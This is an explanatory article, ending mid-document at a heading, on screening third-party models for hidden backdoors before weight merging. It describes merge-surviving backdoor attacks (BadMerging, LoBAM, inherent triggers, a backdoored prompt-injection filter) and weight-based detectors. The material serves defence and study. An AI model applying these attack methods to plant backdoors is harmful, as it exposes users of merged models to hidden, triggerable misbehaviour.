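# Screening models for hidden backdoors before merging them

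## Merging, backdoors and what the merging party knows

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how a network responds to an input. The networks start as copies of the same pre-trained model, which different people then fine-tune, or train further, on different tasks. Merging combines the results without more training, so it takes little computation to produce one model with several skills. Public repositories now hold many fine-tuned models to choose from.

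Merging often means using weights from strangers. One of the models may carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary use would not reveal it. Screening means testing a contributed model, one that somebody else fine-tuned and supplied, to decide whether to accept, reject or repair it before merging. This is the job of the merging party, the person or group that chooses the models and the merging method and is responsible for the result.

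### How merging works

The shared pre-trained model is the base model. Subtract its weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and the remainder is a task vector, with one number for each weight recording how far fine-tuning moved it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the term and showed that adding several task vectors to the base model produces a model that can do all the tasks. Nearly every merging method is a variation on one formula:

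merged weights = base weights + sum of (merging coefficient × task vector)

The merging coefficient is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much of each task vector is added to the base model. Suppose suppliers A, B and C have each fine-tuned the same base model, which has three weights instead of the billions in a real model, and the merging party gives each task vector a coefficient of 0.5.

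| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Task vector A | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Task vector B | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Task vector C | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of task vectors | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sum × 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Merged model | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 |

Supplier C moved the third weight by 0.9, but only 0.45 of that reaches the merged model. Suppliers A and B then shift the same weight a little further, so no supplier alone controls its final value.

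Weight averaging takes the mean of the fine-tuned models' weights. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on language models for finance and Thai, rewrites averaging in the form above with coefficients that must add up to 1. With three models, each coefficient is a third. Task arithmetic drops that condition and applies the same coefficient to every task vector. The merging party picks this coefficient by trying several values on held-out data.

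Both methods suffer when task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy called TIES. It keeps only the largest entries of each task vector (the top 20% in the paper's standard recipe), chooses a sign for each weight, and averages only the remaining entries with that sign. TIES chooses the sign whose entries have the larger total size, so one model with large changes can outvote several with small ones. On the third weight of the example, leaving the trimming aside, the positive entries outweigh A's −0.1, so TIES discards it and averages 0.2 and 0.9 to get 0.55.

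DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues' *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), sets each entry of the task vectors to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p), so that each entry's expected value stays the same. At p = 0.5, A's change of 0.6 becomes either 0 or 1.2. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little loss of performance, provided that fine-tuning had made only small changes (typically within 0.002 per weight). The merging party then combines the resulting vectors using any of the other methods.

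Adaptive merging learns the coefficients. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses one coefficient per task vector, or one for each layer of each task vector, and adjusts them iteratively on unlabelled inputs to make the merged model's predictions more confident. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) avoids this optimisation by counting, for each task, the validation samples that the specialist model gets right and the merged model gets wrong. It then gives more weight to the tasks with the greatest losses.

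Many suppliers publish a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead of a whole model. LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged and stores the change to a weight matrix as two thin matrices whose product is that change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, while the full change would hold 16.8 million. The product has the same shape as the original matrix and serves as its task vector, so the merging party can scale it and add it as before. Adding the thin matrices of two adapters before multiplying gives a different result, because the product then contains cross terms between the two suppliers' matrices.

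It is slightly surprising that merging works, since averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually ruins both. Fine-tuned copies of one base model stay close to it, and *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) explains that intermediate models in that region also perform acceptably. Ilharco's group also found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which limits how much they interfere with each other.

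Merging still lowers accuracy considerably. On eight image-classification tasks with a small vision model (ViT-B/32), Yadav and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.5% for eight separate fine-tuned models, 70.1% for a model merged with task arithmetic and 73.6% for one merged with TIES. With a larger model (ViT-L/14), the figures were 94.2%, 84.5% and 86.0%. A loss of accuracy after merging is therefore normal and is not by itself a sign that one of the suppliers was dishonest.

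### Why people merge

The obvious alternatives to merging require more data or computation. Training one model on all the tasks together requires every owner's data and a large training run. Ensembling, which runs the separate models side by side and combines their answers, requires keeping all of them in service. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* that merging leaves a single model to run. Merging also requires no access to the original training data, which owners often cannot or will not share.

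Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, documents merging in commercial development. Cohere fine-tuned six specialists from a common instruction-following model, one each for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual use and long inputs. It merged the six, trained six more specialists from the result by reinforcement learning, and merged again. It tried more elaborate merging methods but settled on a weighted average, with weights its staff found by manual search. Merging let separate teams work in parallel and rebalance the model afterwards without retraining it. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead combines its specialists by training one model on text they generate, according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026).

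Cohere trained all its specialists itself, so it knew what had gone into them. A party that merges downloaded models lacks that knowledge, and researchers have merged such models since the beginning. Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hugging Face Hub, a public model repository, for checkpoints that could improve four text classifiers. They found 427 compatible ones and tried adding each one's task vector to their own models. The best choices raised average accuracy from 78.1% to 78.6%. They selected by accuracy on held-out data, which is the natural criterion, but a backdoored model can meet it as well as any other.

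### Backdoors and the usual threat model

A trigger can be a small patch in the corner of an image or a rare word in a prompt. The range of triggers for language models has grown. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list single tokens, long text templates, themes, cues that carry over from one language to another, and patterns in the numerical vectors into which a model converts its input. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input rather than a fixed string. Searching for odd words can therefore miss some triggers.

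Researchers judge a backdoored model by two numbers. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose a road-sign classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, but when a certain sticker is in the picture, it labels 900 of 1,000 photographs of signs other than stop signs as "stop sign". Its clean accuracy is 95% and its ASR is 90%. The merging party can measure clean accuracy with any labelled test set, but it cannot measure ASR because it does not have the trigger. Published ASR figures come from experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves.

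*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) states the assumptions that most work on merging shares about what each party knows. One supplier is malicious and the rest are honest. The malicious supplier contributes a single model, either through a public repository or as a partner in a joint project, such as one where companies share models but keep their datasets private. It fully controls the training of its own model but does not know the other models, the merging method or the coefficients. It wants its model to score as well as an honest supplier's on the declared task, and it wants the merged model to score well too, since nobody would deploy one that performs badly.

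Not knowing the coefficient is a real handicap for the attacker. At a coefficient of 0.3, the merged model receives less than a third of the change that the attacker trained, and the backdoor has to work at that strength. But the attacker can infer more than the assumption allows. Zhang and colleagues note that task arithmetic commonly uses a fixed coefficient of 0.3, so a supplier can make a fair guess at the value. It can also guess the likely base model from the one it was asked to fine-tune. The assumptions also don't cover two suppliers working together.

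The merging party has the weights of the base model and of every contributed model, and it chooses the merging method and coefficients. It may also have some unlabelled inputs similar to those the merged model will receive, which adaptive merging requires anyway. It does not have the suppliers' training data, and Yang and colleagues observe that people who publish fine-tuned models often disclose little about that data. The merging party also does not know the trigger, the output that the attacker wants, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

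A malicious supplier can corrupt the task for which it supplied a model (an own-task attack, or "on-task" in Zhang and colleagues' terms) or a task that someone else contributed (an other-task attack, or "off-task"). In their example of an own-task attack, the supplier provides a general image classifier, and its trigger makes the merged model answer "aquarium fish", one of that classifier's own classes. In an other-task attack, the same supplier makes the merged model classify a triggered picture of a speed-limit sign as "stop sign", even though an honest supplier provided the road-sign model.

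An other-task attack is possible because the models in these experiments descend from CLIP, a vision model that classifies an image by comparing it with the class names written as text. All the suppliers share the part that processes the names and leave it unchanged, so a model from one supplier already gives some answer on the other suppliers' classes. The attacker has to know the name of the target class and have a few pictures of it, but does not need the road-sign data or the list of other signs. Testing each contributed model only on the task its supplier declared leaves every other-task backdoor untested, so the merging party has to test each model on all the classes that the merged model will handle.

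### What permission and signatures establish

An authorised model is a contributed model that the merging party has permission to use. The permission usually comes from a licence. Cohere, for example, released the weights of Command A for non-commercial use under a Creative Commons licence with an addendum on acceptable use. A merging party that reads such a licence learns what it may do with the file, and nothing about how the training went. Authorisation settles a legal question, and a supplier can license a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. (Some owners also build a secret fingerprint into their weights, to prove ownership later.)

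A checksum, or cryptographic hash, is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string. If the hash of a merging party's download matches the published hash, the party can be confident that it has the published file. But an intruder who replaces a model on a website can often replace the checksum too, so a match doesn't establish who published the file. Digital signatures let the party check the publisher's identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a scheme in which the software lists every file of the model with its hash in a manifest, and the signature covers the manifest. The user then checks the signature against the identity that the supplier claims.

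Signing of this kind is recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A specification for signing models of any format followed in June, and by May 2026 the software had reached version 1.1.1. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Kaggle, Google's platform for datasets and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This is convenient, but it protects less than signing at the end of training, because a file altered before the upload would still be signed.

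How much these measures help depends on who the attacker is. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before every use, and concludes that users can then trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". This is a sound defence against an outsider who tampers with files between supplier and user. In the usual threat model for merging, though, the attacker is the supplier, who trains the backdoored model and signs it with a valid key, so every check passes. A signed account of the training data would also come from the supplier, so users would still be relying on the supplier's word.

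Signatures are still useful. They rule out tampering in transit, tie a model to an identity that the merging party can hold to account, and help people recognise the same file if someone later finds a backdoor in it. They do not carry over to the merged model, because its weights are new and match none of the original hashes. To keep the model's provenance traceable, the merging party has to sign the merged model and record the source files, merge method and coefficients.

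### Where the merging party can act

Since the paperwork cannot show that contributors trained their models honestly, the merging party has to turn to the models themselves. It can act at four points: on each contributed model's weights, on each model's behaviour when it runs, during the merge, and on the merged model.

Before merging the contributed models, the merging party can inspect their weights by comparing their task vectors and looking for changes that the declared tasks do not explain. This does not require running the models or guessing the trigger.

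Before the merge, the merging party can also run each model by itself on suitable inputs and study its answers or the activity inside the network. This comes closer to the behaviour that matters, but it requires inputs that resemble those of all the tasks.

The merging method and coefficients determine how much of each task vector the merged model retains. The merging party can choose them for safety as well as accuracy, but the best settings for one will not always be the best for the other.

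After merging, the merging party can test the merged model and repair it if necessary. This is the model people will use, and the only one that shows the combined effects of all the suppliers' models. Much of the work also falls at this stage. Cohere, which judged its final model on 500 separate metrics, found that merging was quick and took little compute, while evaluating each merge was the bottleneck. Those merges involved only suppliers that Cohere had no reason to distrust.

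## What merging does to a backdoor in one of the models

Merging changes a backdoor even when whoever merges the models takes no precautions. Some backdoors nearly disappear, while others survive almost intact, and some also interfere with tasks whose model came from an honest supplier.

### Dilution by scaling

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate a backdoor by subtraction. They fine-tune the base model twice on the same task, once honestly and once with a backdoor, and subtract the honest weights from the backdoored ones. They call the difference the backdoor vector. The malicious supplier's task vector is then a sum of two parts:

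malicious task vector = clean task vector + backdoor vector

With task arithmetic or averaging, it follows that

merged weights = weights of an all-clean merge + (merging coefficient × backdoor vector)

In the example with three weights, supplier C moved the third weight by 0.9. If training without the backdoor would have moved it by 0.2, the backdoor vector's entry for that weight is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and merging at a coefficient of 0.5 adds 0.35 of that to the merged model. Experimenters can do this subtraction because they train both versions, but the merging party has no clean version of the model it received.

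Scaling shrinks the clean part of the task vector as much as the backdoor, but the backdoor can weaken more than the task because the merged model also gets the task skill from other sources. When ten suppliers fine-tune for the same task and the coefficient is 0.1, each contributes a tenth of the skill and the tenths add up. Only one supplier contributes the backdoor, so the merged model gets just a tenth of it. When the suppliers work on different tasks, each skill also comes from a single fine-tuned model, but the base model already has part of that skill and has none of a backdoor added during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 59% on six tasks for CLIP before any fine-tuning, and 76.5% after merging six fine-tuned models.

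A classifier outputs whichever class scores highest, so a weakened push towards the attacker's class may not change any outputs. When Pawlak's group added a backdoor vector to a clean model at increasing strength, the ASR climbed steeply while clean accuracy stayed flat. Zhang's group examined the numerical features that the network computes from triggered pictures. At a coefficient of 1, these features form one tight cluster, which the model classifies as the attacker's class. As the coefficient falls, the features separate again, each moving towards its picture's true class.

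Merging can almost entirely disable a backdoor. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a malicious supplier used four older attacks, designed for single models, to plant backdoors in a model for CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, had an attack success rate of 100% on the supplied model and 5% after that model was merged with five clean models by task arithmetic. The most durable of the four, Dynamic Backdoor, fell from 100% to 21%. None of the four exceeded 29% under any of the five merging methods tested.

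### Inherent and injected triggers

Pawlak and colleagues then merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned for the same task, using a coefficient of 0.1. They compared BadNets with BadMerging, which Zhang's group designed for merging, and averaged the results over five target classes. ImageNet100 is a second dataset with 100 classes.

| Task | Attack | Accuracy, ten clean models | Accuracy, one backdoored | ASR after merging |
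|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | BadNets | 89.70% | 89.73% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR100 | BadMerging | 89.70% | 89.74% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet100 | BadNets | 85.88% | 85.88% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet100 | BadMerging | 85.88% | 85.91% | 84.0% |

Merging diluted both attacks equally, and neither affected accuracy, but their triggers work differently. BadNets uses an injected trigger, a pattern that has no particular effect on the base model and works only because one supplier trained a model to respond to it. Scaling that training's contribution down to a tenth leaves almost none of the response. BadMerging uses an inherent trigger, which exploits a weakness already present in the base model: certain patterns push it towards a particular class whatever else the picture contains. Every model fine-tuned from that base may inherit some of this tendency. The malicious supplier's training strengthens the response,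 but part of it is present even at a coefficient of zero, so scaling down cannot remove that part.

The direct evidence comes from merges of only clean models. Pawlak and colleagues found that inherent triggers still worked on these merges, while injected triggers, as expected, had no effect. The inherent triggers' effect weakened as more models were merged if the models all shared one task, but not if they came from different tasks.

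One variant of Zhang and colleagues' attack uses only the trigger, without training the supplied model to respond to it. Before merging, the trigger made the CIFAR100 model predict the attacker's class for 0.45% of pictures, so a test of that model would have found next to nothing. After merging with five other models, the attack success rate was 18% under task arithmetic and 52% under TIES. Zhang's group explains that TIES keeps the merged model closer to the base model, where the weakness lies. Fine-tuning had largely hidden the weakness on the supplier's own task, and merging partly exposed it again.

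The mix of tasks also matters when one model has a backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues merged six models at a coefficient of 0.2, one of them backdoored with BadMerging for CIFAR100. The ASR was 35% when the other five were also CIFAR100 models, and 99.9% when they came from five different tasks. Task vectors for the same task overlap considerably (a cosine similarity of about 0.55, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so the clean models change the same weights as the backdoored one. Between different tasks, Zhang's group measured an average similarity of only 0.042. Being nearly perpendicular keeps clean tasks from interfering with one another, but it also leaves the backdoor undisturbed. Combining different tasks is the more common reason to merge downloaded models.

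Injected triggers fade by default when models are merged, but an attacker who expects this can compensate for it. Pawlak and colleagues also built a strengthened version of the BadNets attack. In the merge of ten, its success rate reached 12% on CIFAR100 and 29% on ImageNet100. In merges of six, it reached 100% while lowering accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Someone merging models would hardly notice a loss that small, given how much merging lowers accuracy anyway.

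The usual threat model assumes only one malicious supplier, and inherent triggers make that assumption more important than it seems. Adding a second backdoor vector to a model raised the ASR of the first attack. The gain was large when the two attacks differed only in random seed or patch position, and smaller when they targeted different classes or came from different tasks. BadMerging's backdoor vectors resemble one another more (0.60 to 0.72) than clean task vectors for the same task do. Two attackers could therefore strengthen each other's attacks without coordinating, by exploiting the same weakness. Defenders can also use this resemblance to repair a model, by subtracting a known backdoor vector to weaken an unknown one.

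### What this means for screening

Rejecting a malicious model removes what its supplier added but leaves the weakness in the base model. In the TIES merge above, the full BadMerging attack had an ASR of 99% on CIFAR100. Replacing the malicious model with an honest one would have reduced the response to the same kind of trigger to about 52%, which is still a serious vulnerability. Anyone can look for such weaknesses in a public base model, so screening suppliers cannot prevent someone who supplied nothing to the merge from exploiting one. Even after every contributed model has passed, the merging party has to test the merged model and repair it if necessary, or start from a different base model.

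Inherent triggers also make it harder to assign blame, because a contributed model may react to a suspicious pattern even if its supplier did nothing wrong. Testing the same pattern on the base model and the other contributed models helps. A reaction they all share suggests that the base model is the source, while a reaction in only one contribution suggests that its supplier is. This evidence can still mislead, since a malicious supplier may have amplified a reaction that is faint in the other models.

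### Persistence and spread

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested how ordinary merging methods affect backdoors before proposing their own defence, DAM. They merged six CLIP models. The two for satellite images (RESISC45 and EuroSAT) carried backdoors made with TrojViT, an attack on single vision models. The other four were clean: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), DTD (textures) and Cars. The table gives the ASR on each task, in per cent, for three merging methods without a defence. The AdaMerging column uses the version with a coefficient for each layer.

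| Task | Clean model | Supplied model | Weight averaging | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | 42.1 | 98.4 (backdoored) | 86.2 | 98.8 | 54.9 |
| EuroSAT | 24.4 | 100.0 (backdoored) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| SVHN | 36.2 | 36.2 (clean) | 73.2 | 49.6 | 38.2 |
| MNIST | 20.8 | 20.8 (clean) | 36.1 | 16.3 | 13.5 |
| DTD | 22.8 | 22.8 (clean) | 26.1 | 19.3 | 23.4 |
| Cars | 2.4 | 2.4 (clean) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

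Yang and colleagues call the pattern in the first two rows backdoor succession, where the merged model inherits the backdoor on the attacked tasks. On EuroSAT, neither averaging nor TIES reduced the ASR. The older attacks in Zhang's experiments collapsed after merging, but TrojViT did not, although it was not designed to survive merging either. A likely reason is that TrojViT's triggers partly work even on models without the backdoor. Clean models already gave the attacker's class for 42% of triggered RESISC45 pictures, though the task has 45 classes.

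The second pattern, which Yang and colleagues call backdoor transfer, is a rise in ASR on tasks whose models were clean. (Pawlak's group uses the same term for one backdoor vector strengthening another.) Under weight averaging, ASR on SVHN rose from 36% to 73%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some weights, so a backdoor in those weights affects all of them. The effect varied by task, however. ASR on MNIST rose by 15 points under averaging but fell under TIES, ASR on DTD barely changed, and ASR on Cars never exceeded its starting value.

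Yang and colleagues compare the merged model with a single clean model, but a merge of six clean models would be a better baseline. Averaging cut SVHN accuracy from 96% to 66%, and any patch may more easily change predictions that are already uncertain. The table is consistent with this explanation, since AdaMerging kept accuracy at 92% and the ASR hardly rose. But a second run, with the MNIST and Cars models also backdoored and SVHN still clean, supports the claim that backdoors spread. SVHN's ASR rose by a further 16 points under both averaging (to 89%) and AdaMerging (to 54%), and loss of accuracy cannot explain the rise because accuracy stayed about the same. MNIST and SVHN both consist of digits, which may be why a backdoor in one carries over to the other.

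Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the spread differently in *From Parameters to Feature Space*. They counted how often the trigger changed the model's answer on tasks the attacker was not targeting, whether or not the new answer was the attacker's class. With BadMerging, the average rose from 56% for the separate models to 70% for the merged model. It rose from 40% to 59% with LoBAM, a related attack. In another combination of tasks, it rose from 32% to 88% with BadMerging.

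These averages hide large differences between tasks. With LoBAM, the share of changed answers rose from 21% to 90% on road signs but fell from 84% to 54% on CIFAR100, the malicious supplier's own task. Merging also reduced ordinary accuracy most on road signs, from 90% to 34%. A model that is wrong two times out of three changes its answers easily, so some of the increase probably reflects fragility rather than the backdoor. The distinction matters less to users, because a small patch that makes the model misread road signs is dangerous whichever class it predicts.

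### Why the ASR needs a clean baseline

Published ASR figures often have a baseline above zero, which is easy to miss. Across the six tasks in Yang and colleagues' study, clean models assigned the attacker's class to an average of 25% of triggered inputs, ranging from 2% on Cars to 42% on RESISC45. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the corresponding figure without an attack never exceeded 0.4%.

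The baseline can rise for several reasons. If the count includes pictures that truly belong to the target class, a perfect model on a task with ten equally common classes scores 10%. Ordinary mistakes add a little more. The trigger may also be inherent, meaning that it sways clean models too, and this effect can be larger than all the others. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with BadMerging, the malicious supplier provided the CIFAR100 model and targeted Cars196, a car-recognition task. The clean Cars196 model alone gave the attacker's class for 79% of triggered pictures, and the merged model did so for 98%. The malicious model therefore accounts for at most 19 percentage points of the 98%.

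The useful measure is the difference between the merged model's ASR and that of a clean model on the same task with the same trigger. After weight averaging, the ASR is 73% on SVHN, 37 points above the baseline, but 26% on DTD, only 3 points above. A defence that left the ASR at 25% would have succeeded completely in Yang's setting but clearly failed in Zhang's. The ASR can even fall below the baseline, as it did on RESISC45 with Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by its estimated importance to the task. The merged model's ASR was 25%, compared with 42% for the clean model. Papers usually use a single clean model as the baseline, but a merge of only clean models, made with the same method and coefficients, would be better because it separates the effect of the backdoor from that of merging.

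A low excess over the baseline means that the malicious supplier added little, but the merged model may still be unsafe. If clean models respond to a trigger 79% of the time, a merged model that does the same is a problem for its users, and comparing it with clean models won't reveal that. A report on a defence should therefore give both the absolute ASR and the baseline.

### BadMerging and LoBAM as test cases

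A defence needs to be tested against an attack that survives merging. Otherwise, researchers will mistake the effect of dilution for the effect of the defence. In the merge of ten models, for example, BadNets failed even without a defence. BadMerging and LoBAM have become the standard harder attacks. Zhu and colleagues test their defence on both, and Yang's group tests DAM on BadMerging and older attacks.

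With six merged models, BadMerging reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% to nearly 100% on the malicious supplier's own task under all five merging methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. Attacks on other tasks, including classes from five different honest suppliers' tasks, reached 89% to nearly 100%. The merged model's average accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of a clean merge's. Adding more honest models lowered the own-task ASR only a little, from 100% with two models in the merge to 93% with eight. Using a larger vision model, ViT-L/14, lowered the ASR by 8 to 10 points.

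BadMerging is much less effective when the attacker has only enough compute for LoRA. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that replacing full fine-tuning with a rank-8 adapter cut its ASR from 99% to 57% on the supplier's own task, and from 98% to 35% on another supplier's. The adapter moved the weights far less, so there was less for the merged model to inherit. For the own-task attack, the distance from the base model was about 5, compared with 129 for full fine-tuning.

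Accepting only adapters would not protect a merging party against LoBAM, an attack in which the malicious model is made with LoRA. On ViT-L/14, Yin and colleagues measured ASRs of 95% to 100% under averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, for both own-task and other-task attacks. AdaMerging was harder to attack, with ASRs of 71% to 90%, but when the honest suppliers also used LoRA, every result was 98% or above. Under task arithmetic, the ASR stayed above 92% for merges of two to eight models.

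Both attacks and all the experiments in this section come from research on CLIP image classifiers. Pawlak and colleagues leave open whether their findings about backdoor vectors apply to language models or to merging methods other than task arithmetic.

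## Screening the weights of each contributed model

If a supplier trained a backdoor into a model, the task vector contains it, and the merging party can examine that vector without running the model. Recognising the backdoor is hard because the merging party has no otherwise identical model without the backdoor to subtract. It can still compare the task vector with those of other models, ideally a large collection in which it knows which models are clean.

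Several recent detectors screen the weights of LoRA adapters for backdoors. Adapters are small and take little compute to train, so researchers can produce hundreds of clean and backdoored ones and fit a classifier to tell them apart.

### Twenty numbers for each adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule for giving a particular response when the trigger appears. Learning such a rule should change the weights mainly in one direction. The detector examines one layer of a language model, specifically its attention mechanism, which uses four weight matrices to relate each word to others. The query and key matrices determine which words the layer draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix determines how it passes the result on.

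For each of the four, the detector multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, to form the update and takes its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of several perpendicular directions. An update of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values. From these and from the entries of the update, the detector computes five statistics:

- The largest singular value.
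- The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and measures the overall size of the update.
- The concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them.
- The spectral entropy, −Σ p ln p, where each p is one singular value's share of that sum. It is 0 when a single direction accounts for the whole update and about 2.77 when all 16 are equally strong.
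- The kurtosis of the entries, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Suppose B has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and A has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). The product BA has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It maps (1, 1) to (4, 4), four times as long, and (1, −1) to (2, −2), twice as long, so its singular values are 4 and 2. The norm is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 4.47 and the concentration is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67. The table compares this update with another of almost the same size.

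| | Rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Rows (4.4, 0) and (0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.47 | 4.40 |
| Concentration | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Kurtosis | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The update on the right acts almost entirely in one direction, as Puertolas Merenciano's group expected of a backdoor. The two updates have nearly the same norm but very different concentration and entropy.

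The detector computes five statistics for each of four matrices, giving 20 numbers per adapter. It puts these on a common scale, and a logistic regression combines them, using learned weights, into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the threshold using adapters they held back from the fitting. If the clean and backdoored scores don't overlap, they place the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one.

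Each of three base models had its own detector: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector was fitted, and its threshold set, using 500 adapters. Of these, 400 were clean and came from eight datasets covering tasks such as mathematics, programming and question answering. The other 100 had backdoors, half triggered by a rare token and half by an ordinary-looking phrase, and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. Each detector was then tested on 50 more clean adapters and 50 more backdoored ones, and all three classified all 100 correctly.

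No single statistic worked as well. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Averaged over the four matrices, the largest singular value and the norm had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.65. Concentration and entropy reached 0.75 to 0.83, and kurtosis ranged from 0.79 on Gemma to 0.98 on Llama.

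### Norms across the whole adapter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a single statistic that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in a narrower setting. The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. When the input cites a certain kind of technical standard, the backdoored filter lets the injection through. In each of the model's 28 layers, an adapter updates four matrices in the attention mechanism and three in the MLP, which processes each word separately, for a total of 196 matrices.

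For each of the 196 updates, Lelle divides the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) in four clean adapters, and from 1.062 to 1.119 in 30 backdoored ones. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. (The study also has a detector that runs the adapters on probe inputs.)

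In the published ranges, the gap between the groups is 0.010 and the spread among the clean adapters is 0.028. These figures don't support Lelle's description of the gap as roughly ten times the spread.

### A classifier on the raw weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network classifier that learns the useful features from labelled adapters. The classifier takes as input a stack of the updates to every layer's query and value matrices. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers, so the classifier begins with a convolutional layer that condenses the input.

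Sun's group also published a benchmark of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Most settings have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, a fifth of which are reserved for testing. PEFTGuard correctly classified 98% to 100% of the test adapters for each of seven base language models. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. PEFTGuard also reached 99.7% accuracy on adapters for an image classifier, where the trigger was a BadNets patch. Accuracy was still 97% with only 100 training adapters, so whoever merges the models would not need a huge collection, but they would have to create the backdoored half themselves.

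### What a perfect score supports

A detector that makes mistakes fairly often can still get a perfect score on a small test. If it wrongly flags a share p of all clean adapters, the probability that it flags none of n clean test adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper 95% bound, the largest p that is still plausible after a perfect score. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. The same calculation applies to the share of backdoors the detector misses, with n as the number of backdoored test adapters.

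Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per base model. Their scores were perfect, but with so few adapters, the true false-alarm and miss rates could each be as high as about 6%. At a 6% false-alarm rate, someone screening six clean adapters before merging would have a 31% chance of flagging at least one. When backdoors are rare, most flagged models may be clean. Showing that either error rate is below 1% requires about 300 tests without a mistake, on clean adapters for false alarms and on backdoored ones for misses.

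The rule does not apply to false alarms in Lelle's experiment, because Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of having the highest value of the five and causing a false alarm.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the test adapters are a random sample of the adapters the detector will screen in use. Puertolas Merenciano's test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training backdoors. A bound of 6% on missed backdoors therefore applies only to those kinds of trigger, planted in the same way, and doesn't cover a malicious supplier who uses a different trigger or planting method.

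### Backdoor or training recipe?

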